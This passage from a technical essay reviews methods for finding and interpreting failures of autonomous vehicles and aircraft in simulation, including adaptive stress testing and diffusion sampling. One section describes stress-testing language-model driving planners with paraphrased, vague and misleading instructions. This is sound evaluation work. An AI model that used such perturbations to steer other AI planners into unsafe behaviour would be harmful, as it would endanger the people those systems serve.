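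A single chain of samples tends to stay with one kind of failure, so Delecki and colleagues ran between 10 and 30 chains from different starts. This finds more kinds of failure but can misrepresent how common each one is. Suppose a system fails when a single Gaussian push is above +5 or below −6, and half the chains start on each side. If no chain crosses over, half of the samples will be below −6, although only about one failure in 290 actually occurs there. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also uses derivatives to sample several failures at once. Neither approach works on a compiled commercial planner, because it doesn't provide derivatives.

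The second alternative needs no derivatives but suits only problems with a few variables. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They varied two quantities, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. After each round of tests they fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at every untested point and how uncertain that prediction is. Three rules then chose the next points to test:

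- a likely point where the prediction is most uncertain;
- a point on the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- a point drawn from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its likelihood.

Evaluating the fitted model takes little compute, so Moss and colleagues could estimate the failure probability by adding up the likelihood of the predicted failures on a grid of 500 × 500 points. The same tests also yield individual failures, including the most likely one found. At the time, the method was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

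A grid has too many points to search when the disturbances change at every time step. Allowing two values for each of the 600 disturbances at the crosswalk gives about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. A tester could still use the method on a truck by replacing the changing sensor error with a constant offset in each direction, which leaves two variables. That would be a sensible test for a misaligned sensor but would miss any failure that depends on timing.

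### The truck and the cut-in

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues from Stanford and Torc Robotics applied AST and diffusion sampling to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Earlier published tests of these methods on road vehicles had used simple driving programs, such as the one at the crosswalk. Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, was still testing on public roads in early 2026 as it prepared for a commercial launch.

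The planner evaluates many long paths, chooses among them by a hierarchy of rules, and adjusts the chosen path for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides and separate modes for highway driving, arrival and departure. Warner and colleagues connected the planner to a commercial simulator and treated it as a black box. The test scene is the highway cut-in. The disturbances are errors in the other vehicle's perceived position, and their likelihoods come from the requirement-based noise model.

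The researchers first ran 2,000 simulations with random errors, and none ended in a collision. By the 3/*n* rule, the true collision rate under that noise model could be as high as 0.15%, or about one in 670 cut-ins. The Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of random runs, so the commercial planner was at least 250 times more reliable in this comparison. The Intelligent Driver Model's collisions seem to have been gentle, though, at a relative speed of around 1 m/s.

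Each search method had 1,000 training runs and 300 evaluation runs.

| | Random errors | AST | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share that ended in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Mean log-likelihood | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Mean squared relative speed at impact | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Both methods found collisions, which random testing had failed to do. Even diffusion sampling produced nine collisions in 300 runs, about 20 times the highest rate consistent with the random runs. If speeds are in metres per second, typical impacts were serious, at about 13 m/s with AST and 11 m/s with diffusion sampling.

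Surprisingly, the failures from diffusion sampling have higher log-likelihoods than those from AST, by about 1,380 log units. AST searches for the most likely failure, while diffusion sampling tries to reproduce typical failures, which should have much lower log-likelihoods.

### Why the less likely failures came from AST

A rough conversion of the gap into sensor errors assumes that the other vehicle is 50 m ahead and one lane across, that all collisions happen after the same number of steps, and that the errors from diffusion sampling are of ordinary size. The last assumption is plausible because Warner and colleagues found that the method's likelihoods were similar to those of random runs. An ordinary step then has a log-likelihood of about −2.0, which implies about 735 steps per run. For an AST run of the same length to have a log-likelihood of −2,870, its errors must be about 1.7 times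 as large as ordinary ones, on average over the run.

A run of that length with no errors at all would score about −750. The most likely failure is at least as probable as any that diffusion sampling found, so its score lies between −1,491 and −750. The average AST collision therefore scored at least 1,380 below the most likely failure, which is the path AST is designed to find. Differences in run length could change these figures, and the published computing times, which average 32 seconds per AST run in training and 66 in evaluation, don't help to settle the lengths.

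The penalty for not failing is an obvious possible cause. Warner and colleagues set it to 5,000 for the main experiment, plus a further penalty for distance. Without the distance term, AST's agent scored about −3,140 per run, while an agent that behaved like the diffusion model, with more likely errors but a collision in only 3% of runs, would score about −6,340. The reward therefore strongly favours an agent that reliably makes the truck fail using large errors over one that seldom does so using small errors.

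Even with the penalty, the reward ranks more probable collisions above the improbable ones. An agent that could replay one average collision from diffusion sampling every time would score −1,491, far better than −3,140, but the solver didn't find that better path. The penalty probably influenced which path an imperfect agent settled on, because such an agent needs a wide margin to cause a collision every time.

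Limited training seems the most important explanation. The mean log-likelihood was −4,506 over the training runs and −2,870 in evaluation, so the agent had improved a great deal during training and might well have improved further with more. Each method had 100,000 runs in the lander and F-16 tests, a hundred times as many as in the truck test. The main experiment also used the smallest store of past experience that Warner and colleagues had tried, although the largest had given more probable failures.

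The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. This helps it explore, but every random variation around the chosen error makes the run less likely. The agent's needless errors to the right before the crash lower the likelihood further, though Warner and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap they explain.

An average can also hide how likely a method's best failure is. In the pendulum test by Delecki and colleagues, the gradient-based sampler's failures had a lower mean log-likelihood than those from random runs (−24.7 against −18.4), but the sampler's best failure was more likely (−8.2 against −13.8). A tester looking for the most likely failure should therefore compare the best paths. Warner and colleagues plotted the likelihood of every collision against its severity and concluded that diffusion sampling consistently found the most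 likely failures. If so, averaging explains little of the gap on the truck.

Diffusion sampling had hardly been trained either. Its first 500 runs used random errors, which cause a collision in fewer than 0.15% of runs. That is less than one collision per 500 runs on average, so at first it had little to learn from except near misses. It then had one more batch of 500 runs and a second round of training. With so few rounds, it probably stayed close to the disturbance model, which would explain both its low share of collisions and their high likelihood. The experiment is good evidence that diffusion sampling finds more probable failures than AST when each has only 1,000 runs, but weak evidence about what either would find with a hundred times as many.

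Most of the evidence that diffusion sampling finds more *diverse* failures also comes from the earlier tests. Nine collisions are too few to show how many ways the truck can fail, and Warner and colleagues report no measure of their diversity.

### Neither percentage is a collision rate

The 94.6% and the 3.1%, like the 18% for aircraft encounters, measure how good each search is at causing collisions. A better search would raise them even if the truck stayed the same.

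*Importance sampling* can turn such runs into an estimate of the real failure rate. It weights each failing run by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the density of its disturbances under the disturbance model divided by their density under the program that chose them. In the ten-push example, suppose a program draws each push from a Gaussian centred on 1 instead of 0, so that half of its runs end at 10 or beyond. A run that ends at position *S* gets the weight e^(5−*S*), which is 0.0067 at 10 and 0.0009 at 12. Adding up the weights of the failing runs and dividing by the number of all runs gives the correct probability, 0.078%, instead of 50%.

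Lipkis and Agogino propose using an agent trained to cause failures as a sampler, then weighting its runs to recover the true failure probability. Warner and colleagues describe both their methods as importance sampling but report only unweighted percentages. Weighting AST's runs would probably not have worked, because its errors are so much larger than ordinary ones that nearly all its collisions would get weights close to zero. The estimate would miss the more ordinary failures that make up most of the risk. Even a good estimate would apply only to this cut-in and this noise model, and would not be a failure rate per mile.

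### Sorting the collisions with principal components

An engineer can't tell what to repair from a list of 300 noise sequences. Warner and colleagues summarized theirs with *principal component analysis*, which finds the patterns along which a set of sequences varies most. The first component captures the most variation, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. If a few components capture most of the variation, the sequences are largely alike.

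Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues had used the same tool on their diffusion samples and obtained simple descriptions that an engineer can act on. For the pendulum, the two groups of failures corresponded to a steady push to the left or to the right. For the lander, they corresponded to constant offsets in its measured position and orientation, which made it drift off course.

For the truck, Warner and colleagues analysed 300 collisions caused by the trained AST agent. They treated errors along the road and across it separately, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group the components into three clusters, which they describe as distinct failure modes. The components were largest just before impact, which suggests that errors matter most then. Errors across the road followed a consistent pattern in nearly all the collisions, but errors along the road varied much more, and their first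 three components explained only 40% of the variation. Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road have the larger effect on whether the truck handles the cut-in.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the variation alone. Principal components describe how failures differ from one another, and an error that every collision requires will hardly differ at all. In the ten-push example, all ten pushes moving together causes the failure. Among the failing runs, the variance in that direction is only about 0.07, compared with 1 in each of the other nine directions, so principal component analysis would rank the cause of the failure last. The truck may be similar, because Warner and colleagues also say that a collision requires a bias to the left, which is an error across the road. To find out which direction matters more, a tester could remove the errors in one direction from each collision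 and run it again.

The three clusters call for similar caution, because they may be variations on one failure. Warner and colleagues say elsewhere that AST suffered from mode collapse, meaning its failures all followed a single pattern, and the K-means clustering algorithm divides any data into as many groups as the user asks for. The analysis also leaves out the failures from diffusion sampling, which were more probable and would interest the manufacturer more.

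Warner and colleagues then ran the analysis backwards to reconstruct one general noise sequence from each cluster, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these sequences, the truck collided in every scenario they tried, including ones similar but not identical to the original. Engineers can therefore test each new version of the planner by replaying three short recordings instead of 300.

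The reconstruction adds the average of all 300 noise sequences back in, so the average may be mostly responsible for the collisions. Replaying the average alone would show whether the components contribute anything. The trained agent itself caused a collision in every run when the other vehicle cut in 5 m nearer or 5 m further away, compared with 94.6% of runs in the scene it had trained on. This suggests a coarse error that defeats the planner in many similar situations, which is useful to know, but it also fits the evidence that AST used larger errors than it needed.

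### Collisions the truck could not avoid

Warner and colleagues calculated the deceleration needed to prevent each of the nine collisions from diffusion sampling. Four required more than 7 m/s², the hardest the truck can brake, so they classified these as physically unavoidable. They classified the other five as planner failures because the truck could have braked hard enough but didn't. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without contact.

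Calling these crashes "unavoidable" may be too lenient to the truck. The required deceleration is usually calculated as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, so it rises steeply as the gap closes. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it passes the 7 m/s² limit once the gap is below 7.1 m, even if the truck had plenty of time to brake before that. In these runs it crossed the limit 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier. The calculation shows only that the truck couldn't stop at the last moment, not whether earlier braking would have prevented the crash, which a designer would want to know.

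Warner and colleagues don't report the same classification for the AST collisions. Those involved larger sensor errors and faster impacts, so more of them may have been unavoidable by the time the truck detected the vehicle's true position.

### One scene, one sponsor, no road test

The detailed results all come from one family of highway cut-ins, with two small changes in distance. The search could set only position errors, although Warner and colleagues suggest also studying errors in heading and velocity. They report one figure for each method and no spread over repeated training runs. The F-16 results show how much that spread can matter for AST.

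Torc helped pay for the work through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and three of the nine authors work there. A manufacturer has good reasons to want its planner's failures found, but it also benefits if the planner looks reliable, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to its software. The most favorable result for the planner is that 2,000 random runs produced no failures, which supports only the 0.15% limit on the failure rate. The paper doesn't say whether Torc changed the planner in response to any of the collisions.

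Warner and colleagues leave open whether the noise sequences would cause trouble for a real truck, and nobody has yet shown that they would. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, gives reason to doubt it, warning that failures found in simulators often do not transfer to the real world. Its method uses a few tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions of where failures lie, then chooses further tests that are both realistic and different from one another. In driving, robot manipulation and quadruped walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

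## What a failure path reveals about a policy

Suppose that a controller tries to keep some quantity at zero, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step it halves the current error, and a random push with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 then adds to what remains. If *e*ₜ is the error after step *t* and *x*ₜ is the push,

*e*ₜ = ½*e*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ.

The run is long, and it fails if the error is 4 or more at the last step.

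By the end of the run, the controller has halved the effect of the second-last push once, the effect of the push before it twice, and so on. The most likely way to reach 4 is to make each push proportional to the fraction of it that remains at the end. The last three pushes are therefore 0.75, 1.5 and 3, and earlier ones are smaller. The squares of all the pushes add up to 12, so the log-likelihood is 6 lower than that of an undisturbed run.

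Another controller overcorrects. It turns each error into half its opposite, so the ½ in the formula becomes −½.

| Controller | Last three pushes | Last three errors |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the error | 0.75, 1.5, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Overcorrects | 0.75, −1.5, 3 | 1, −2, 4 |

The squares are the same, so the two failures are equally likely. The controllers also fail equally often, in about one run in 3,800, so a Monte Carlo estimate of the failure rate couldn't distinguish them either. The shape of the failure path does distinguish them. In one path, each push is −2 times the one before it, and an engineer can work out from this that the controller multiplies errors by −½.

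A randomly sampled failure is a less reliable guide to a policy than the most likely failure. When a random run of the overcorrecting controller ends at 4, the third-to-last push is negative about 22% of the time, although it is positive on the most likely path.

When there are hundreds of disturbances and a neural network replaces ½, nobody can identify the flaw in this way just by looking at the path, so analysts need other methods to infer causes from paths.

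### Rules that separate failures from safe runs

The aircraft researchers first sorted the simulated near mid-air collisions by hand. That takes someone who knows the system well, and it becomes impractical with hundreds of failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues automated the sorting with a *grammar-based decision tree* in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017).

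An ordinary decision tree sorts cases by comparing one number, such as the climb rate at second 20, with a threshold, so it can miss the same manoeuvre if it happens three seconds later. The grammar-based tree uses tests written in *temporal logic*, which has operators for "at some point" and "at all times". A test might be whether, at some point, an advisory is active while the vertical rate is below a given value. The grammar lists the parts that a test may contain. At each split in the tree, a program creates new tests by swapping and replacing parts of the best ones so far, selecting for short tests that separate failures from safe runs. The test results along a branch, joined by "and", describe the category at its end.

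Lee and colleagues applied this to 10,000 two-aircraft encounters from stress tests of an ACAS X prototype, of which 863 ended in a near collision. Each encounter had 77 recorded variables over 50 seconds. The tree was at most four questions deep and produced six categories of near collision. In one, the aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's delay, a type the researchers had also found by hand. In another, the aircraft cross safely and ACAS X withholds an advisory to avoid an unnecessary alert, but the aircraft then manoeuvre back towards each other.

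The tree classified 95.9% of test encounters correctly, but calling every encounter safe would be right 91.4% of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it accounts for both missed near collisions and false alarms. Averaged over the two classes, the tree's F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary tree.

One of the six categories contains only two encounters, possibly because of the formula for choosing questions. As printed, the formula adds the impurities of the two groups a question creates without weighting them by size. Suppose one question puts 800 of the near collisions in a group of 1,600 encounters, leaving 63 among the other 8,400, and another separates just two near collisions from everything else. The first question is far more useful, but its total impurity is 0.51 and the second's is 0.16, so the formula selects the second. With weighting by size, it would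 select the first.

A rule can also separate failures from safe runs without describing a cause. ACAS X strengthens its advisories as danger grows, so the rule "the advisory becomes stronger in the last ten seconds" might predict near collisions well. But suppressing stronger advisories would probably make such collisions more likely.

### Descriptions that produce new failures

A stricter test of a description is to generate new runs that fit it and count how many fail. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) built this test into the search in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, and Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, presents the same technique. Their program evolves descriptions of the disturbances in temporal logic. To score a description, it converts it into limits on certain disturbances, samples the rest from the disturbance model, and simulates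 the results. A run scores its likelihood if it fails and zero if it is safe. The best description therefore produces failures reliably with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

In the first scene, a car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. At each 0.18-second step, the oncoming driver may change speed, switch the turn signal or change course. The table gives the results for two of the three starts.

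| What normally happens | Description found | Share of matching runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns before the other arrives | The other driver accelerates hard in the first two steps | 96.8% |
| The car waits for the other to pass | The other driver switches the turn signal at the first step and drives straight on | 99.4% |

The second description points to the driving program's rule for predicting what oncoming cars will do from their turn signals. For a third start, the description was that the other driver either signals or brakes hard. That description is incomplete, since only 16.4% of the runs matching it failed, but this is still far more than the 0.18% that failed under a baseline that chose all disturbances equally often.

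Because these disturbances come from a finite list, a description also has a true probability. Hard acceleration has a probability of 0.001 per step, so two in a row happen once in a million runs. The turn signal case requires only one event this rare, so it is a thousand times more probable. The likelihoods that Corso and Kochenderfer report for the two cases, 0.78 and 0.82, do not reflect this difference because they are averages over all the disturbances in a run, most of which are ordinary.

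### Which parts of the scene caused the crash

Neither method examines why one particular run failed. *Actual causality*, a theory associated with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, explains a particular outcome by considering what would have happened if parts of the same situation had been different. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied it to a simulated car whose neural network steers it round obstacles on a track. They removed some of the obstacles and reran the simulation.

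A *sufficient* explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. The car must hit the same obstacle as before, since removing one obstacle can send it into another. Obstacles that the car never observed can't be part of the explanation.

Across 32 crashes, the median explanation had two obstacles on tracks with six obstacles, and three on tracks with 15. Trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulations with 15 obstacles. Another method removes obstacles at random to estimate which ones matter, then tries those first. It needed 399 simulations and found explanations of the same median size. With only six obstacles, the estimation took more simulations than it saved, and the method needed 237 instead of 64.

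Knowing what is enough to cause a crash doesn't tell an engineer how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example in which the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash on their own, but so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 therefore changes nothing. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent the crash, so they form a *necessary* explanation, although those two alone wouldn't cause it. (Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but nobody learns anything from that.)

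Yaacov and colleagues used necessary explanations to find the smallest change to a scene that avoids the crash. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for an earlier method that learns a model of the system and 1.03 for random changes. In the simpler of their two simulators, random changes also avoided the crash every time, so the benefit there was a smaller change. Their definition counts any different outcome as success, including a crash into another obstacle, so an engineer would want to check that the car reaches the end of the track.

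The same analysis could work on disturbances, by setting them to zero instead of removing obstacles, but the most likely failure is poorly suited to it. In the example with two controllers, the path ends at exactly 4, the failure threshold, so removing any push prevents the failure. Even the push ten steps before the last, which is about 0.003, counts as necessary. The analyst can solve this by adding a small margin, such as counting errors of 3.5 or more as failures during the analysis. The last two pushes are then sufficient together. They contribute 3 and 0.75 to the final error, so neither is enough alone.

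### A flight planner that mishandled close waypoints

Moss and colleagues found failures with a simple cause in the path-prediction software of a commercial flight management system still in development. They simulated routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints, and the search chose the waypoints and the wind. Each search method had 5,000 attempts.

| Method | Failures |
|---|---|
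| Routes from the navigational database | 0 |
| Random waypoints | 5 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

Many failures came from the same waypoint appearing twice in a row. Others, which only adaptive stress testing found, came from waypoints very close together. In one, two waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past where it should have ended. The thousands of failures therefore seem to come from one or two flaws, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures differ only slightly.

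How much the flaw matters depends on where flight plans come from. Sampled database routes never triggered it, so it may be irrelevant to standard procedures. But an operator defines the flight plan and could plausibly enter a waypoint twice. The disturbance model draws distances from a bell curve centered on 50 nautical miles and doesn't represent typing errors, so its likelihoods don't help determine how much the flaw matters. Moss and colleagues say that each failure would need testing on the full flight management system to find out how it would affect an aircraft.

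### An aircraft that lost the centreline

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) traced a failure to something in the camera image. In the simulation, a Cessna taxis at 5 m/s while a neural network steers it from one picture per second, reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A failure is a deviation of more than 10 m from the centreline. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

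The search chooses only a direction and a limit, δ, on how much any pixel may change, because setting 128 pixels separately at every step would give it far too many choices. A verification program then calculates which picture within that limit changes the steering most. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and smaller limits count as more likely.

With two choices per step, full left or full right, the search found no failure at a limit of 0.027 but found one at 0.028. At 0.04, steering left at every step pushed the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 steps. At 0.035 that wasn't enough, and the search found a less obvious path that steered the aircraft right first, then sharply left across the centreline and off the other side.

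The altered pictures changed the steering most when the aircraft was crossing the gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the network relies on the dashes, so they repeated the same disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge in the runs where it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway in the others. This is good evidence that the network relies on the dashes, because only the aircraft's position relative to the paint differed between runs.

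The evidence that such a failure is likely is much weaker. Likelihood in the disturbance model depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so a carefully calculated disturbance is treated as being as likely as random noise of the same size. When Julian and colleagues instead applied the most damaging of 5,000 random changes at every step, with pixel changes limited to 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. The failure shows where the network is fragile, but dirt or glare on a real camera might never produce those pictures.

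The search also missed more likely paths. With six choices per step and the same limit of 0.035, tree search returned a failure with a log-likelihood of −250, in which the aircraft swung back and forth like a pendulum. The failure it found with two choices had a log-likelihood of −148, and both of those choices were among the six. An engineer who saw only the pendulum path might have looked for a fault in how the controller damps oscillations, even though a shorter, more likely path existed.

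### When the disturbance is a change of wording

Some recent planners use a language model that receives a description of the scene or an instruction in words. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) extended adaptive stress testing to such planners in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, out of concern that noisy sensors make unsafe output more likely. One of the two kinds of change they study is rewording the same content.

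Sensor noise has a measurable physical distribution. An instruction's wording needs a substitute for that distribution, and the right one depends on who writes the instruction. If a passenger speaks it, records of what passengers say could supply the distribution, as radar records do for aircraft. If the developer writes a fixed template and software fills in the numbers, the wording never varies in use. Rewording the template then tests a design decision, and it makes no sense to ask how likely the new wording is.

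Without records, a tester could rank wordings by the probability a language model assigns them. Sentences are discrete, so this avoids the problems with densities, but longer sentences usually score lower because they contain more words. The tester could instead count edits, but that is a poor guide to likelihood. For example, changing "left" to "right" is a single edit that hardly any passenger would make by accident.

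In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) measured the effect of instruction wording without assigning probabilities. They tested two language-guided driving programs in the CARLA simulator, keeping the route, traffic and random seed fixed. For each instruction, they used templates to produce eight versions in each of four groups. The table shows the average driving score, out of 100, for one of the programs, LMDrive.

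| Instruction | Short routes | Full track |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 40.8 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 28.5 |
| Typing errors and changed capitals | 56.0 | 45.1 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 31.2 |

On short routes, a harmless paraphrase lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points, nearly all of it because the program completed less of the route. Its score for avoiding collisions and traffic violations hardly changed, so a tester who counted only collisions might have found no problem. On the full track, paraphrases and typing errors raised the score. Typing errors are unlikely to improve driving, so the program may be sensitive to any change in its input, and part of the difference may be chance.

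The vague instructions include a case that no driver could handle. Hamid and colleagues replace "make a left turn" with "make a turn up ahead" and count this as preserving the goal, but a program that turns right follows the new instruction and still fails the route.

Some planners seem less sensitive to wording. *PlanU* (2025) reports that shuffling the sentences of a prompt, or adding irrelevant ones, barely affected its language-model planner on a simulated salad-making task. Neither result estimates how often wording causes failures in use. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own adversarial questions, which measure vulnerability under pressure and aren't a sample of what users ask.

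### Is the policy to blame?

A failure path is evidence about the whole simulation, not only the driving or flying policy. The failure might come from an error in the simulator, an unrealistic disturbance model, or a situation that nobody could have survived, and each possibility has its own check.

| Possible source | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Replay the disturbances with a different policy | The new policy avoids the failure |
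| Simulator | Replay them in another simulator, or with shorter time steps | The failure disappears |
| Disturbance model | Rescore the path under another plausible model | The path drops far down the ranking |
| Unavoidable situation | Keep the disturbances fixed and search over the system's own actions | No action avoids the failure |

Checking the disturbance model can overturn a diagnosis. In the two-controller example, the controllers are equally safe when the pushes are independent, even though overcorrection looks like a flaw. If successive pushes instead have a correlation of ½, as a gusting wind might produce, the controller that halves the error fails in about 0.37% of runs, because pushes in the same direction build up. The overcorrecting controller fails in about 0.0004%, nearly a thousand times less often. If successive pushes tend to alternate in direction, the controller that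 halves the error is safer. The failure path correctly shows what a controller does, but whether that is a weakness depends on the pushes the controller will meet.

Corso and Kochenderfer's crosswalk results also changed with the disturbance model. With accurate sensors, the best description was a tiny, steady acceleration of the pedestrian. With noisier sensors, it was a larger acceleration together with a constant error in the pedestrian's measured velocity. The driving program was the same in both cases, but an engineer would look at the car's planning in the first and its perception in the second.

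To decide whether a failure was avoidable, the tester has to consider what information was available to the system. In one of the six categories of near collision, an aircraft suddenly climbs or dives towards the other. In the example that Lee and colleagues plot, this happens five seconds before the near collision. The pilots take at least that long to respond to an advisory, so none issued after the manoeuvre began could have helped. A search over all possible advisories would still find one that prevents the near collision, but issuing it before the manoeuvre began would require knowledge of the future. The search should therefore change the system's actions only from the moment the danger becomes visible.

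Replaying the failure with a real alternative policy avoids this problem, since that policy has no foresight either. The differential search that Lee and colleagues used to compare ACAS X with TCAS does this automatically, because it looks for failures that the baseline survives. The baseline's survival proves that the failure was avoidable, but not that the baseline is better overall. A driving program that ignores turn signals would avoid the left-turn collision, but it might also wait unnecessarily for every oncoming car that signals a turn.

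### After the repair

There is much less evidence about repairing systems than about finding their failures. Moss and colleagues gave the failures they found to the system's engineers, Lee and colleagues say that their categories informed the development of ACAS X, and Julian and colleagues left it to future work to make the network more robust. None of them reports searching a repaired system for new failures.

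*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a well-designed retraining experiment. Boeing gave a team at Berkeley a taxiing network without describing its training images, so the team didn't know in advance where the gaps in those images were. The team retrained the network with the same number of images and the same training settings, so any improvement would have to come from the choice of images or from chance, not from having more of them.

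Replaying the old failure is a weak test of a repair, because the repaired policy may fail just as often along a different path. Suppose an engineer sees the alternating path in the two-controller example and replaces the overcorrecting controller with the one that halves the error. The final error on that path falls from 4 to 2.4, which no longer counts as a failure. But the new controller still fails in about one run in 3,800, as often as the old one, along a path where the pushes all point the same way. Only a new search or fresh random runs would reveal this.

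A differential search is useful here, with the repaired version as the system under test and the old version as the baseline. Lee and colleagues suggest this use, called regression testing. In this example, it would find the path of growing pushes.

A better repair is to remove the whole error at every step. The final error then equals the last push, and the controller fails about once in 32,000 runs, roughly an eighth as often as before. The most likely failure is then a single push of 4 at the last step. That push comes after the controller's last correction, so no correction could prevent the failure.

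## What may be concluded from a search

Suppose a team repairs its controller, searches again, and finds only a very improbable failure, or none. The team would like to conclude that any other failures are even less likely, or that no likely ones remain, and that the real system will behave like the simulated one. Each conclusion depends on assumptions that the search doesn't check.

### What the most likely failure bounds

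In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues argue that finding the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", because all the others are at most as likely. Written out, the argument is:

1. The search returned the most likely failing path.
2. The disturbance model gives every path its true likelihood.
3. Therefore no other failing path is more likely than this one.

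A tester can rarely be sure that the solver found the most likely failure. It may have stopped at a local peak, in which case some other failure is more likely than the one it returned. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method can converge locally and that it needs accurate models.

Even when both premises are true, the bound applies only to single paths. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand other failures each have a probability of one in two million. Each of the thousand is within the bound, but together they have a probability of one in 2,000, which is 500 times that of the most likely failure.

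To bound the total probability of failure, we need a limit on the number of possible failures. If a run contains ten disturbances with two possible values each, there are only 1,024 sequences, so the total can't exceed 1,024 times the probability of the most likely failure. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is about 0.1%. With 100 such disturbances, there are about 10³⁰ sequences, and the same calculation gives a bound far above 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

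A similar argument works for continuous disturbances if they are all Gaussian. In standard coordinates, the most likely failure is the failing point closest to the origin, so the total failure probability can't exceed the chance that a random run lands at least that far out. In the ten-push example this chance is 44%, while the true failure probability is 0.078%. The crosswalk scene has about 600 disturbance values, and an ordinary run lies about 24 standard deviations from the origin. The argument could limit the total to one in a million only if the most likely failure were about 28 standard deviations away. At 5 standard deviations, the limit would be practically 100%.

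A lower bound on the total probability of failure is much easier to get. When the disturbances come from a finite list, the total is at least the probability of any failure the search finds, however poor the solver. In the left-turn test by Corso and Kochenderfer, the other driver accelerates hard in the first two steps about once in a million runs, and nearly all of those runs fail. Under their disturbance model, the failure rate from that start is therefore at least about one in a million. A search can show that a system fails too often, but the most likely failure it finds can't alone show that the system is safe enough.

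### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched. To conclude that a given one of those 82 starts has no likely near collision, an engineer would have to accept all of the following:

- the search would have found a likely near collision if there was one;
- the encounter model gives the pilots' manoeuvres roughly the right probabilities;
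- the simulated aircraft, sensors and pilots behave like real ones.

The last premise is false in known ways, because the simulated sensors have no noise and the simulated pilots always comply eventually. On the first premise, Lee and colleagues say that when a search finds no near collision, they can't tell whether none was reachable or the search missed it.

How much this matters depends on the share of failures that the search misses. If the search finds a near collision from 90% of the starts where one is possible, then one is possible from about 20 of the 100 starts, and only two of the 82 clean results are wrong. If it finds one from half of them, then one is possible from 36 starts, and 18 of the clean results are wrong. Both cases fit the 18 starts from which the search found a near collision. In the experiment with time limits, the tree search found more near collisions when it had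 longer to run, so the shorter searches did miss some.

Testers can measure the miss rate with *planted faults*. They insert one known fault into each of several copies of the system and run the search on each copy. If the search finds all the faults in a set of 30, the 3/*n* rule puts the miss rate below about 10%. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and an engineer may not think to plant the kind that the search tends to miss.

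Another check is to run a second solver. At the crosswalk, separately trained networks revealed at least five dangerous starts that Koren and Kochenderfer's single adversary had missed. The overlap between two solvers can also give a rough estimate of how many starts with failures both missed. Suppose one solver finds failures at 18 starts and another at 20, with 15 starts in common. The second solver finds 15 of the first one's 18, or 83%. If it also finds 83% of the starts with failures that the first one misses, there are about 24 in total. Together the solvers find 23, so both miss about one. But solvers that follow the same miss distance tend to miss the same failures, which makes this estimate too low.

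On a small enough problem, a tester can compare the solver with an exhaustive search. Suppose a pedestrian can only slow down, hold speed or speed up, and chooses once every half second for five seconds. That makes 59,049 possible runs, few enough to simulate them all and rank the failures exactly. If the solver misses the most likely failure here, there is little reason to trust it on the full problem, and even if it finds that failure, it may still do badly with 600 continuous values.

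The simulator also affects how much evidence of safety a clean result provides. *SimFusion* (2026) compares fast and detailed simulators on three automated driving problems. The fast simulator ran the most tests in every configuration but found the fewest failures. Many clean runs may therefore mean only that the simulator left out whatever causes the failures. A method that chose between the two simulators for each test found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

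### From the simulator to the real machine

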